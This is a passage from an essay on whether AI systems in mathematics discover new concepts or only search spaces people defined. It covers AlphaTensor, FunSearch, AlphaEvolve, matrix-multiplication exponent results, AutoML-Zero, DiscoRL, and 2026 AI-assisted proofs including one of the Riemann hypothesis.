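| Full system | 2.5% | 5.7% | 12.7% |
| No reward for proofs | 2.4% | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| No sceptical agent | 2.4% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| Random noise added to the proof score | 1.2% | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| Formula search alone, with random settings | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Rewarding proofs made no visible difference to how often the system wrote down Euler's V − E + F, but it seems to have made the system write down b₁ more often. The 95% intervals for b₁ are 4.5% to 7.2% with the reward and 2.3% to 4.3% without it. This fits the history, in which Euler found his formula by looking for patterns, and mathematicians arrived at homology while trying to prove and correct his formula.

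An undirected search could plausibly find b₁ = 0, although Aggarwal and colleagues take the zeros in the last row as a sign that such a search is hopeless here. The condition means that nullity(∂₁) equals rank(∂₂), and there are only 28 ways to equate two of the eight quantities the system could use. The formula search probably missed this equation because it favours equations that hold for all the surfaces, and this one holds only for spheres.

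The system's best statement came from a harder collection that included surfaces in several pieces. In modern terms, it is that if V − E + F = b₂, then b₀ = b₁. This is true and links the two ways of calculating Euler's number, which was Aggarwal and colleagues' goal. But it is an odd observation and much less useful than the general equation, which is not among their published examples. One example does conclude that V − E + F = 2, but only by assuming that b₁ is both 0 and 2, which is impossible.

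People also translated the system's statements, which it wrote in terms of ranks, nullities, heights and widths. The system had no way to name b₁ or save it for later use. In Asvin G.'s terms, b₁ may have become an implicit concept, a pattern that guided the search, but it did not become an explicit one.

The designers also gave the system the matrices at the start, with the ranks and nullities already calculated, and gave the prover the relation between rank and nullity. For the simpler surfaces, they gave the prover b₀ = 1 and b₂ = 1 as assumptions. Representing a surface by matrices was itself a breakthrough in the history of homology, and Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot entirely control for this. They still believe the system essentially meets a challenge from the mathematician Michael Harris, who proposed giving an AI system Euclid's axioms and waiting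 to see whether it would rediscover V − E + F. Harris's version is considerably harder because the system would have to come up with the surfaces, and a reason to count their parts, by itself.

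## Algorithms discovered by AI

In the homology experiment, people chose to represent surfaces by matrices, and this choice largely decided what the system could find. AI systems that discover algorithms have broken records that had stood for decades, but most of them also searched a space that people had defined. Matrix multiplication is a good test of whether such a system can also change the space it searches. Mathematicians have rewritten the problem several times since 1969, and AI systems made progress on it in 2022, 2025 and 2026.

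### Seven multiplications instead of eight

The schoolbook method of multiplying two 2×2 matrices A and B computes each of the four entries of the product C from a row of A and a column of B. For example:

C₁₂ = A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂

Four entries with two products each take eight multiplications, and n×n matrices take n³. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly tried to prove that 2×2 matrices need all eight. Quanta Magazine (2021) tells how he failed to find a proof and then realised that seven are enough:

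- M₁ = (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂)
- M₂ = (A₂₁ + A₂₂)B₁₁
- M₃ = A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂)
- M₄ = A₂₂(B₂₁ − B₁₁)
- M₅ = (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂
- M₆ = (A₂₁ − A₁₁)(B₁₁ + B₁₂)
- M₇ = (A₁₂ − A₂₂)(B₂₁ + B₂₂)

Adding and subtracting these products then gives the four entries of C. For instance, C₁₂ = M₃ + M₅, because the A₁₁B₂₂ terms cancel. The others are C₁₁ = M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇, C₂₁ = M₂ + M₄ and C₂₂ = M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆.

The formulas never swap the order of a product, so they still work if the entries are themselves matrices. A large matrix can therefore be cut into four blocks, each block into four smaller ones, and so on. If n = 2ᵏ, there are k rounds of cutting, and the number of multiplications is

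7ᵏ = n^(log₂ 7) ≈ n^2.81

For n = 1,024, that is about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. The extra additions do not affect the exponent. Mathematicians write ω for the smallest exponent that any method can approach. ω is at least 2 because the product has n² entries.

### Recasting the problem as a tensor

Searching for better formulas requires a way to write down all the candidates. The task of multiplying two 2×2 matrices, A and B, to get C can be represented by a 4×4×4 array of numbers, called a tensor. Each position in the tensor corresponds to one entry from each of A, B and C. It contains a 1 if the product of the entries from A and B is a term in the sum for the entry of C, and a 0 otherwise. Eight of the 64 positions contain a 1.

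For each multiplication, an algorithm takes a weighted sum of the entries of A with weights u and a weighted sum of the entries of B with weights v, multiplies the two sums, and adds the product to the entries of C with weights w. Each multiplication therefore contributes an array whose number at position (a, b, c) is uₐ × v_b × w_c. An algorithm with seven multiplications writes the tensor as a sum of seven such arrays. The tensor's rank is the smallest number of such arrays that add up to it.

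People took this step, and everything AI later found depends on it. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) divides the history of bounding ω into inventing frameworks and finding good examples within them. In 1987 Strassen introduced a framework called the laser method, which takes a tensor whose powers need few multiplications to compute and extracts many separate matrix multiplications from those powers. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd refined the method in 1990 and lowered the bound to 2.3755. More than three decades of further work on the same family of tensors lowered it only to 2.371177.

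The framework was part of the reason. Li cites a 2015 proof that even a broad generalisation of the laser method, applied to these tensors, cannot give a bound below 2.3078, so no search within that framework, however good, could have found a lower one.

### AlphaTensor's game

AlphaTensor, which DeepMind published in 2022, treated tensor decomposition as a single-player game. The board started as the matrix multiplication tensor. Each move subtracted one simple array and lost the player a point, so the best game reached all zeros in the fewest moves. As in AlphaGo, a trained network suggested moves and a search explored their consequences.

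The designers allowed only the weights −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. For 4×4 matrices, a move consists of 48 such weights, so there are 5⁴⁸, or about 10³³, possible moves at every step. Decomposing a tensor is hard, but adding up random simple arrays produces a tensor whose decomposition is already known, so the designers also gave the network solved examples made this way. Training took about a week, with 64 specialised processor cores updating the network and 1,600 copies of the program playing games.

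Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method that needs 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor matched 49 at this size and reduced the number of multiplications for some other sizes, such as from 80 to 76 for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 one.

These were real discoveries, but they lay within a space that people had defined completely. AlphaTensor could not change the tensor or what a move meant. Its learned ability to recognize promising subtractions was an implicit concept in Asvin G.'s sense. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer used a more conventional search to reduce its 96 multiplications for 5×5 matrices, in the same 1 + 1 = 0 arithmetic, to 95.

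### Propose, run, score, keep

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, search among programs instead of decompositions. In both, a language model proposes a program, the system runs it, and an evaluation function written by people scores the result. The system stores the program in a database. Later prompts draw mainly on high-scoring programs, but the system also keeps a variety of programs so that the search does not settle too early on one approach.

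FunSearch's best-known result, from 2023, is on a puzzle similar to the card game Set. Each point has n coordinates, each with three possible values, and the aim is to choose as many points as possible with no three in a line. People wrote a program that adds points in order of priority and skips any point that would complete a line. The language model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 of the 6,561 points, and the previous record was 496. Its searches typically used on the order of a million samples from the language model.

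FunSearch's output was a short program, so the researchers could read it. While working on a related problem, they noticed that the code treated certain groups of coordinates alike. They restricted the next search to solutions with that symmetry and got a better result. FunSearch had found an example of the symmetry, but people turned the symmetry into an explicit concept.

AlphaEvolve (2025) could edit whole files with hundreds of lines, and thousands of samples were often enough, though testing one program could take hours on many processors. For matrix multiplication, it started from a standard program that gradually adjusts the weights of a decomposition to reduce the error. To find a better search method, AlphaEvolve then changed parts of this program, including how the program chose its starting point and pushed the weights towards exact values. A program's score was the smallest number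 of multiplications for which it found an exact decomposition.

AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with complex entries that takes 48 multiplications, the first improvement on 49 for such matrices in 56 years. The method uses i even when the matrices contain only real numbers, much as Bombelli used √−1 in a calculation whose answer was 4. Other researchers soon found a 48-multiplication method without complex numbers. Applied repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices, a 48-multiplication method gives the exponent log₄ 48 ≈ 2.79. That is slightly better than Strassen's 2.81 but much worse than the 2.37 that the laser method had already achieved for enormous matrices.

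### How OpenAI's model reached 9/4

In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof by an unreleased model that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof starts with polynomials. Multiplying a polynomial with a coefficients by one with b coefficients takes only a + b − 1 multiplications, instead of a × b. For instance, the product of 2 + 3t and 1 + 4t is 2 at t = 0, 25 at t = 1 and 3 at t = −1. Finding these three values takes three multiplications, and the only polynomial of degree 2 that fits them is 2 + 11t + 12t².

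The proof then gets to matrices by breaking large polynomial products into smaller ones. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) describes the techniques involved. One of them computes three smaller products with a single multiplication of f by a long polynomial g. The lowest coefficients of g hold one polynomial to be multiplied by f, the highest hold another, and a third product of a slightly different kind fits into the gap between them. The smallest products, in which one factor is a constant, are also the simplest matrix products.

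These pieces share one of their three sides, so they cannot be added together as separate problems. Strassen met this difficulty in 1987 with a tensor made of two pieces. They shared an index that labels columns in one piece and rows in the other. Merging the pieces into one larger matrix multiplication would have given him a bound of 2.322, but they could not be merged, so he gave up part of the structure and got 2.479.

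Li considers the central part of OpenAI's work to be a lemma that makes the merger possible after all, and calls it the untwisting lemma. The argument introduces an auxiliary tensor for multiplying polynomials, uses it to separate the pieces, and then cancels most of it, like a catalyst in chemistry. This leaves a loss of a factor of 2, which becomes negligible when the argument is applied to very high powers of the tensor. The lemma improves the bound from Strassen's 1987 tensor from 2.479 to 2.322, which is lower than every bound known before OpenAI's results. The 2.3078 limit no longer applies because the auxiliary tensor takes the argument outside the framework for which that limit holds.

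### How new the ideas were

Outside experts agree that the proof contains something new, but they trace much of it to older work. Amanov and colleagues credit it with new ideas. Li calls the lemma a new technique, yet describes its main step as an asymmetric use of Strassen's laser method, which specialists already knew. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) replaces another large part of the proof with a variant of a tool from Coppersmith and Winograd. It still needs a principle for separating pieces that share a side, which suggests that this principle is the new part.

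In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) looked for new devices in 38 groups of OpenAI's results. Xie rates the 9/4 argument as new for a proof about ω, but notes that part of it follows a template in another 2026 work that OpenAI's manuscript did not cite. Xie found no new foundational theory in any group. These verdicts are provisional and came from AI readings of the papers.

A better sign of a new concept is that other people can use it elsewhere. In 2013 Henry Cohn and Christopher Umans asked how much easier matrix multiplication becomes if every term in the product may carry an arbitrary nonzero weight. Li uses the lemma to prove in a few lines that the weights do not change the exponent. Amanov and colleagues extend the method to rectangular matrices and show that multiplying an n²×n matrix by an n×n² matrix takes only slightly more than n⁴ operations, about as many as there are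 entries in the answer. The lemma therefore meets the test that Girard's use of complex roots suggested, although it was people who recognised its generality, named it and found these further uses.

OpenAI's proof did not construct an algorithm. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, developed one from the trick of filling the gap. Suppose we want to multiply the same polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂, …, P_{c+1}. We can multiply A by only c combinations instead:

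P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃, …, P_c − zP_{c+1}

If we shift each result by one more place than the last and add them up, everything in the middle cancels and leaves AP₁ − zᶜAP_{c+1}. When c is large enough, these two products do not overlap. We can read off AP₁, and the differences then give AP₂, AP₃ and so on. The empty space between the two products has room for part of one more product, so c multiplications yield c + 2 results. The combinations are slightly longer than the original polynomials, which uses up some of the gain. Repeating the construction in many variables gives any exponent above

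(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, which is below the old record, and with c = 100 it is about 2.261. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the whole expression approaches 9/4. The matrices would have to be far too large for practical use.

### Proving that nothing faster exists

Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of these ingredients can give a bound below 9/4, which left open whether a different method could. In November 2026, OpenAI's model proved that no method can, so ω is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected ω to be 2.

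Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the argument, which is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin.
2. Consider networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, where each node looks at no more than three bits. The supposed algorithm would make it possible to compress such networks over and over.
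3. A separate theorem shows that these networks cannot become cheaper than a certain limit.
4. Repeated compression would break that limit, so no such algorithm exists.

The compression uses geometry, assigning each tensor a number that behaves like a distance. The three indices of a matrix product form a triangle, and the critical case is a tripod with three equal arms, which gives the exponent 9/4. The proof also shows that, for every n, multiplying n×n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. Earlier lower bounds were a constant times n², such as 2.5n². The new bound is larger than 2.5n² when n exceeds 625.

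Linking matrix multiplication to a test for repeated words looks like what Fanelli calls structural mediation, in which a new object connects distant problems. But specialists have had little time to identify which parts of the 111-page proof are new. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more shocked by the existence of any lower bound above 2 than by the value 9/4, and expects people may need years to understand such solutions. His reaction is good evidence that the problem was hard, but offers little evidence of how the model solved it.

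OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking for the results in the company's October release. That is modest compared with AlphaTensor's week of training, at least if we leave out the computing used to train OpenAI's model.

### Algorithms for learning

A system could also search for better ways to learn. AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published in 2020, began with empty programs. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the correct answers. The system repeatedly picked a good program from a small random sample, copied it with a random change, and removed the oldest program from the population.

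The available operations included adding numbers and multiplying vectors, but no ready-made learning method. Yet evolution arrived at programs that learn as follows. Given inputs x and weights w, a program predicts the sum of each weight times its input. If the correct answer is y and the prediction is s, it changes the weights to

w + η(y − s)x

where η is a small number. With w = (0, 0), x = (1, 2), y = 1 and η = 0.1, the prediction is 0 and the new weights are (0.1, 0.2), which predict 0.5. This is gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks: it moves each weight in the direction that reduces the squared error. Later programs became small neural networks with further refinements. When training examples were scarce, evolution added random noise, which resembles a technique that people use for the same purpose.

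The starting programs did not contain gradient descent, but it could be written with the operations that people had chosen. The three-part structure also separated predicting from learning in advance. AutoML-Zero did not label the code it evolved, so people had to recognise it as gradient descent.

DiscoRL, published in 2025 by Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, searches for rules of reinforcement learning. In most such rules, designers decide what an agent should predict, such as the total reward it can expect from its current position. DiscoRL's agents make some standard predictions, but they also produce two lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes the agent's experience as input and sets targets for its actions, its standard predictions and both lists, and the agent adjusts towards those targets. Training changes the meta-network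 so that agents that follow its targets collect more reward.

| | AutoML-Zero | DiscoRL |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | Programs built from about 65 basic mathematical operations | Weights of the meta-network that sets the agents' targets |
| Score | Accuracy at telling two kinds of small image apart | Reward collected by agents in 57 Atari games |
| Compute | Around 10,000 processes for several days | 1,024 specialised processor cores for about 64 hours |
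| Gain | 84.1% correct, against 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network | A typical Atari score of 13.9, where random play is 0 and a human is 1; better than all earlier rules |

The rule also worked well on games outside its training. When the researchers examined the unassigned numbers, they found that some of them changed shortly before large rewards or before the agent became more or less certain of what to do. Removing these predictions made the agents perform worse, so the predictions were useful, unlike most of the lemmas in LEGO-Prover's library. But the predictions remain implicit concepts, because nobody has named or defined them.

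### Whether a rich language removes the distinction

One could argue that searching a space and changing it differ only in degree, because a system that searches among programs can write a program that defines a new representation and then searches it. AlphaEvolve did something close to this when it rewrote the search for decompositions. Library learning makes such definitions available for later tasks.

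Pass's construction supports the argument. Each of his formulas multiplies matrices of some fixed size with a fixed number of multiplications, so it is also a winning sequence of moves in AlphaTensor's game, given an enormous board and a wider choice of weights. The game therefore already contained methods with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4. AlphaTensor could never have reached them by subtracting one array at a time, but a page of algebra about polynomials is enough to derive them. The new idea changed which methods were reachable, and reachability is a matter of degree.

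A richer language can still leave good programs hard to find. AutoML-Zero reports that good programs were so rare in its search space that random sampling was practically hopeless on harder tasks. Evolution did much better because partly correct programs scored higher than useless ones, so the search could build on them.

A completed game with 48 moves proves that 48 multiplications are enough, but no number of games can prove that every method for every size of matrix obeys the lower bound of n^(9/4)/2. Similarly, laying dominoes on the mutilated chessboard can never show why all attempts fail. AlphaEvolve's loop would not have helped either, however expressive its programming language, because its score improved with smaller decompositions but not with proofs that they cannot exist.

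A search among formal proofs could give that credit. Lean can express both ω ≤ 9/4 and ω ≥ 9/4, and its kernel can check a proof of either. So the argument from rich languages holds if the language includes proofs and the verifier accepts impossibility results, but it fails when the accepted rules have to change. The lower bound did not require such a change, because OpenAI's formal proof uses only Lean's standard axioms, so the result could already be derived from accepted mathematics. By contrast, no search through proofs valid under the rules accepted in 1500 could have produced a number whose square is −1.

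## How much was conceptually new in AI proofs of open problems

OpenAI's lower bound for matrix multiplication and the other famous results that AI systems proved in 2026 all answered questions that people had posed, in terms that people had defined. But a proof can introduce a concept that isn't in the question. Euler's proof about the bridges of Königsberg did this by counting the bridges at each part of the city. To find out whether the 2026 proofs contain new concepts, we have to look at how they work, which is much easier for some proofs than for others.

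### The unit distance counterexample

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid does better if we choose the unit well. Suppose neighbouring grid points are 1 apart and we take √65 as the unit. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², every point far from the edge has 16 others at that distance, so a large grid has nearly 8n pairs. Numbers that are a sum of two squares in more ways give more pairs, but the gain grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any δ above zero, however small, the number of pairs should stay below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

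On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. It shows that, for some fixed δ, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. Human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks.

The model used algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers. In hindsight, the connection is visible in the grid. We can label its points with complex numbers a + bi, and in this number system 65 factorises as (8 + i)(8 − i) and as (7 + 4i)(7 − 4i), which correspond to the two ways of writing it as a sum of two squares. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026), an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, argues that an expert in algebraic number theory who set out to find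 a counterexample would probably have succeeded. But such experts had no particular reason to work on this problem, and most people who did were trying to prove Erdős right.

Persistence also mattered. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains that the construction involves a difficult and tedious high-dimensional shape, with no sign along the way that it will succeed. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman said that AI systems can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than people. Several experts OpenAI consulted thought a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been much richer mathematically than a counterexample.

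On Fanelli's scale of novelty, the counterexample used a representation that was new to geometry but not to mathematics, since number theorists already had the concepts. In Boden's terms, this was combinational creativity. Other mathematicians quickly improved the result, which shows that they could use the combination too.

### 372 problems in one release

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Of the 372, it fully solved 63% and settled special cases of another 27%, and 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Most of the results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

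Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples. The August essay had sorted AI's mathematical successes into counterexamples and applications of known techniques that experts had not thought to try on a particular problem. A search can sometimes find a counterexample without much theory. The essay's main example, the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, was hard to find among many possibilities but quick to check. Most of the October results needed a general argument, so a search for examples could not have produced them.

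Many of the proofs may still belong to the essay's second kind. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer described a favourite trick of his for studying manifolds, spaces that look flat from close up, as the surface of the Earth does. He replaces the manifold with a different kind of object, from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. OpenAI's model used this trick, and two papers based on it, to solve two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative.

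Sauer's praise is compatible with the essay's view of known techniques, because the trick was his own and he was impressed by where the model had used it. He also remarked that mathematicians themselves are said to have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If so, much human research would count as the same kind of creativity.

Another October result did not use a concept that people had been looking for. Hilbert's tenth problem, in its original form, asks for an algorithm that can tell whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that there is none. The version for fractions stayed open because nobody could find a suitable formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, which would have let them extend the 1970 result. Leech and colleagues report that the model's 62-page proof does not need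 such a formula. Researchers who had treated the missing formula as the main obstacle may have to think about the problem differently, even if the proof contains no concept of comparable importance.

AI has also found objects that people had defined long before. According to Quanta Magazine, a language model found a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, which mathematicians had been looking for since 1947. Such a structure divides the sphere into patches and labels the points of each patch with complex numbers, so that the labels fit together where patches overlap. The discovery was difficult, but mathematicians already knew what would count as success, whereas nobody before Cardano was searching for a number whose square is −1.

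### A strip without zeros

Number theorists were most excited about an October result on the zeta function. For a complex number s with real part above 1, the function is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

A standard method extends the zeta function to every other complex number except 1. In 1859 Riemann conjectured that all its zeros have real part ½, apart from well-understood ones at the negative even numbers. This conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, matters because the zeros determine how far the number of primes below x can differ from a standard estimate. If no zero has a real part above θ, the error is at most roughly x^θ.

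Before October, nobody could rule out zeros of the zeta function with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that no zero has a real part above 7/8. There are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰, and the theorem limits the error in estimating that count to roughly 10³⁵. The Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10²⁰.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed only hidden connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected such a result to need new ones. The number theorist Alexander Dunn, who with Maksym Radziwiłł pioneered some of the techniques the proof builds on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

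Leech and colleagues judge the proof's originality more harshly, quoting a comment that there was "nothing much" but adding a question mark. They note that the paper proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after removing the multiples of many primes. The paper's stated contribution is making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

Making two methods compatible could matter more than "nothing much" suggests, because results from one can then help with problems that previously belonged to the other. Fanelli's transfer costs are meant to capture this kind of change. Four other papers in the October release already cite the result, and at least one later paper builds on it. The connection's importance will depend on whether it helps with questions that have little to do with the zeta function.

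### Stepanov's method and the missing multiplicity

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. In August, Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis but produced only a side result about the zeta function. Anthropic described that result as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

The November proof derives from a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov introduced in the 1960s for a related problem. That problem involves counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system, instead of counting primes. For example, among the remainders after division by 7, the equation y² = x³ + 1 has 11 solutions. The expected number is 7, and by a known theorem the count differs from it by at most 2√7, or about 5.3. More generally, in a system with q elements, the difference is at most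 a constant times √q.

Stepanov's method gives an upper bound on the number of solutions, N. In simplified form, it goes as follows:

1. Build a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and make each of these zeros count m times. For example, 3 is a double root of (x − 3)², so its multiplicity is 2.
2. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere has at most as many roots as its degree, even when multiple roots count several times. So if the degree is D, then mN ≤ D.
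3. Suppose that D = q(m + 1). Then N ≤ q + q/m.

Raising the multiplicity m makes this bound sharp. When q = 10,000, the bound falls from a useless 20,000 at m = 1 to 10,100 at m = 100, which is √q.

Multiplicity is easy to recognise for a polynomial, because a multiple root is also a root of the polynomial's derivative. Whole numbers have no derivative, so it is hard to see what could play the same role in a count of primes. Alpöge used theta lifts instead. Automorphic forms are highly symmetrical functions that encode information about primes, and a theta lift turns an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into one for another. The proof chains many lifts together, each imitating some multiplicity. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, or about 1,000 when X is a million. This matches the multiplicity of √q in the simplified version of Stepanov's method.

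*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes how the rest of the proof works. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. With γ ≈ 0.577, define

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

where the sum runs over all n up to y. When y is 10, the sum is about 9.11 and G is about 1.86. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G always stays close to log 2π, or about 1.84, with a difference of at most roughly 0.046√y. The argument, somewhat simplified, has three steps:

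1. The theta lifts show that combinations of sums like G rise no higher than about √y throughout certain long intervals. Each interval runs from some Y to Y^(3/2), and there are such intervals for arbitrarily large Y.
2. A zero with real part σ above ½ would add a wave to G whose height grows like y^σ. In a late enough interval, the wave would rise above the limit. So there is no such zero.
3. The relevant zeros come in mirror-image pairs, with real parts σ and 1 − σ. Since none lie to the right of ½, none lie to the left either.

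The last two steps use well-understood techniques. Any major new concept in the proof is therefore likely to be in the first.

### Who contributed which idea

Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length, is the main evidence about who did what:

| Idea | Source |
|---|---|
| Bounding a count by means of multiplicity | Stepanov |
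| A determinant argument that resembles Stepanov's method without multiplicity | OpenAI's October release |
| Combining two ideas in a simpler setting, and finding the right setting for primes | Alpöge, working with Claude |
| Making the chain about √X lifts long | Claude |
| Much of the technical work on automorphic forms | Claude |

Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the right situation and that Claude then began to leave him "in awe". Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, interprets him as crediting Claude with the idea of the chain itself. Alpöge is less specific in the announcement, where he writes that the simpler setting "led us to examine" chains of theta lifts and explicitly credits Claude with the length. He works for the company that makes Claude and wrote the announcement within days of finishing the proof, so a full record of the conversations would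 be better evidence.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* that the proof needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician and that current AI could not have found it alone. Alpöge's account supports the first claim but is little evidence either way on the second, because nobody knows what Claude would have done with the same computing power and no guide. OpenAI's model proved the zero-free strip only weeks earlier, though OpenAI has said the result did not come from its standard procedure.

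As far as the announcement shows, the proof's central idea is to use theta lifts in place of multiplicity. Both concepts were familiar, but mathematicians had not combined them in this way, and the combination is much less obvious than comparing the heart to a pump. It could also be the beginning of a new concept, "multiplicity for whole numbers". Bombelli calculated with *più di meno* before anyone could say what it was, and this idea may be at a similar stage. For it to become a concept, mathematicians would have to define it independently of this proof and find that it obeys useful rules.

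### A proof that nobody could explain

It is hard to say more because Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code. The original archive has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no comments. Maier reports that it contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge drafted a prose version of more than 250,000 pages with Claude but chose not to publish it. Within days, several independent checkers had accepted the Lean proof, but nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

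A concept as useful as the chessboard colouring could in principle be somewhere in the 17 million lines of code, under a name that means nothing to a reader. Most definitions in a large Lean proof are bookkeeping, and a list of the ones in this code would be as hard to interpret as LEGO-Prover's library of lemmas.

This is also a reason for caution about the negative verdicts. Marcus wrote that nobody had yet drawn general lessons from the proof and that, as far as he had heard, it introduced no new techniques or concepts. That was a fair description on 22 November, two days after the announcement, but nobody had read the proof by then, so people would have known little about any new concepts even if it contained them.

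A written explanation may not match the formal proof. OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean proof of its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. According to Torres, a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen shows that the two proofs do not correspond. A reader who finds a new concept in the written proof therefore cannot assume that the Lean proof uses it. The Riemann proof had no written version, but readers will have to check later explanations of it against the code.

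Mathematicians started on such explanations almost immediately. On 21 November Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide he had written with the help of several AI systems. A day later he extended it to 265 pages. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, but does not prove any of them outright. It also works through the simplest case of the construction in full. So by late November readers could follow the last part of the argument in ordinary mathematical terms, but much of the hardest part still existed only in Lean.

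On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, published a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and a more readable edition has about 300,000. Rubinstein reports that the compact edition passed every check the next day. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre of Cambridge's mathematics department on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof.

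The shorter versions make it more practical to look for new concepts. One could take each definition that is not already in Lean's mathematical library, replace it everywhere with what it stands for, and measure how much longer the proof becomes. Definitions that shorten the proof a lot, in many different places, would be good candidates for new concepts. DreamCoder applies the same description-length test to its library. A mathematician would still have to judge whether the definitions would be useful in other proofs.

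The October release presents a similar task on a larger scale. Henry Wilton, another mathematician who responded to Proofs and Prompts, found that the quality of the papers varied wildly and expected checking and digesting them to take months. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results from AI. But it published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results, so for most results outsiders can study the finished argument but not how the model reached it.

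### Two counterexamples in December

In the first days of December, AI models settled two more famous problems. OpenAI's model constructed exotic spheres in four dimensions, which disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. An exotic sphere can be continuously stretched into an ordinary one, but every way of doing this creates something like a crease. Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, which concerns operators, rules that move the points of a space around. A rotation of ordinary space, for example, keeps its axis in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace. The problem was whether every well-behaved operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space has something similar, and Claude constructed one that does not.

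In both cases, mathematicians already knew what kind of object they were looking for. John Milnor had found exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956, and others had constructed operators without invariant subspaces on other infinite-dimensional spaces. Any new concepts would be in the constructions, which specialists have had only days to study. Claude's paper is five pages long, so specialists may identify its ideas much sooner than those in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

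### Solving a problem and reorganising a field

The Riemann hypothesis illustrates Fanelli's distinction between solving a famous problem and making it easier to get from one problem to another. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". The new proof made all of them unconditional at once. But mathematicians had derived those results from the hypothesis years earlier, so the proof did not make any of those steps easier. The number of consequences is evidence that the problem was important, but not evidence of whether its solution contained a new concept.

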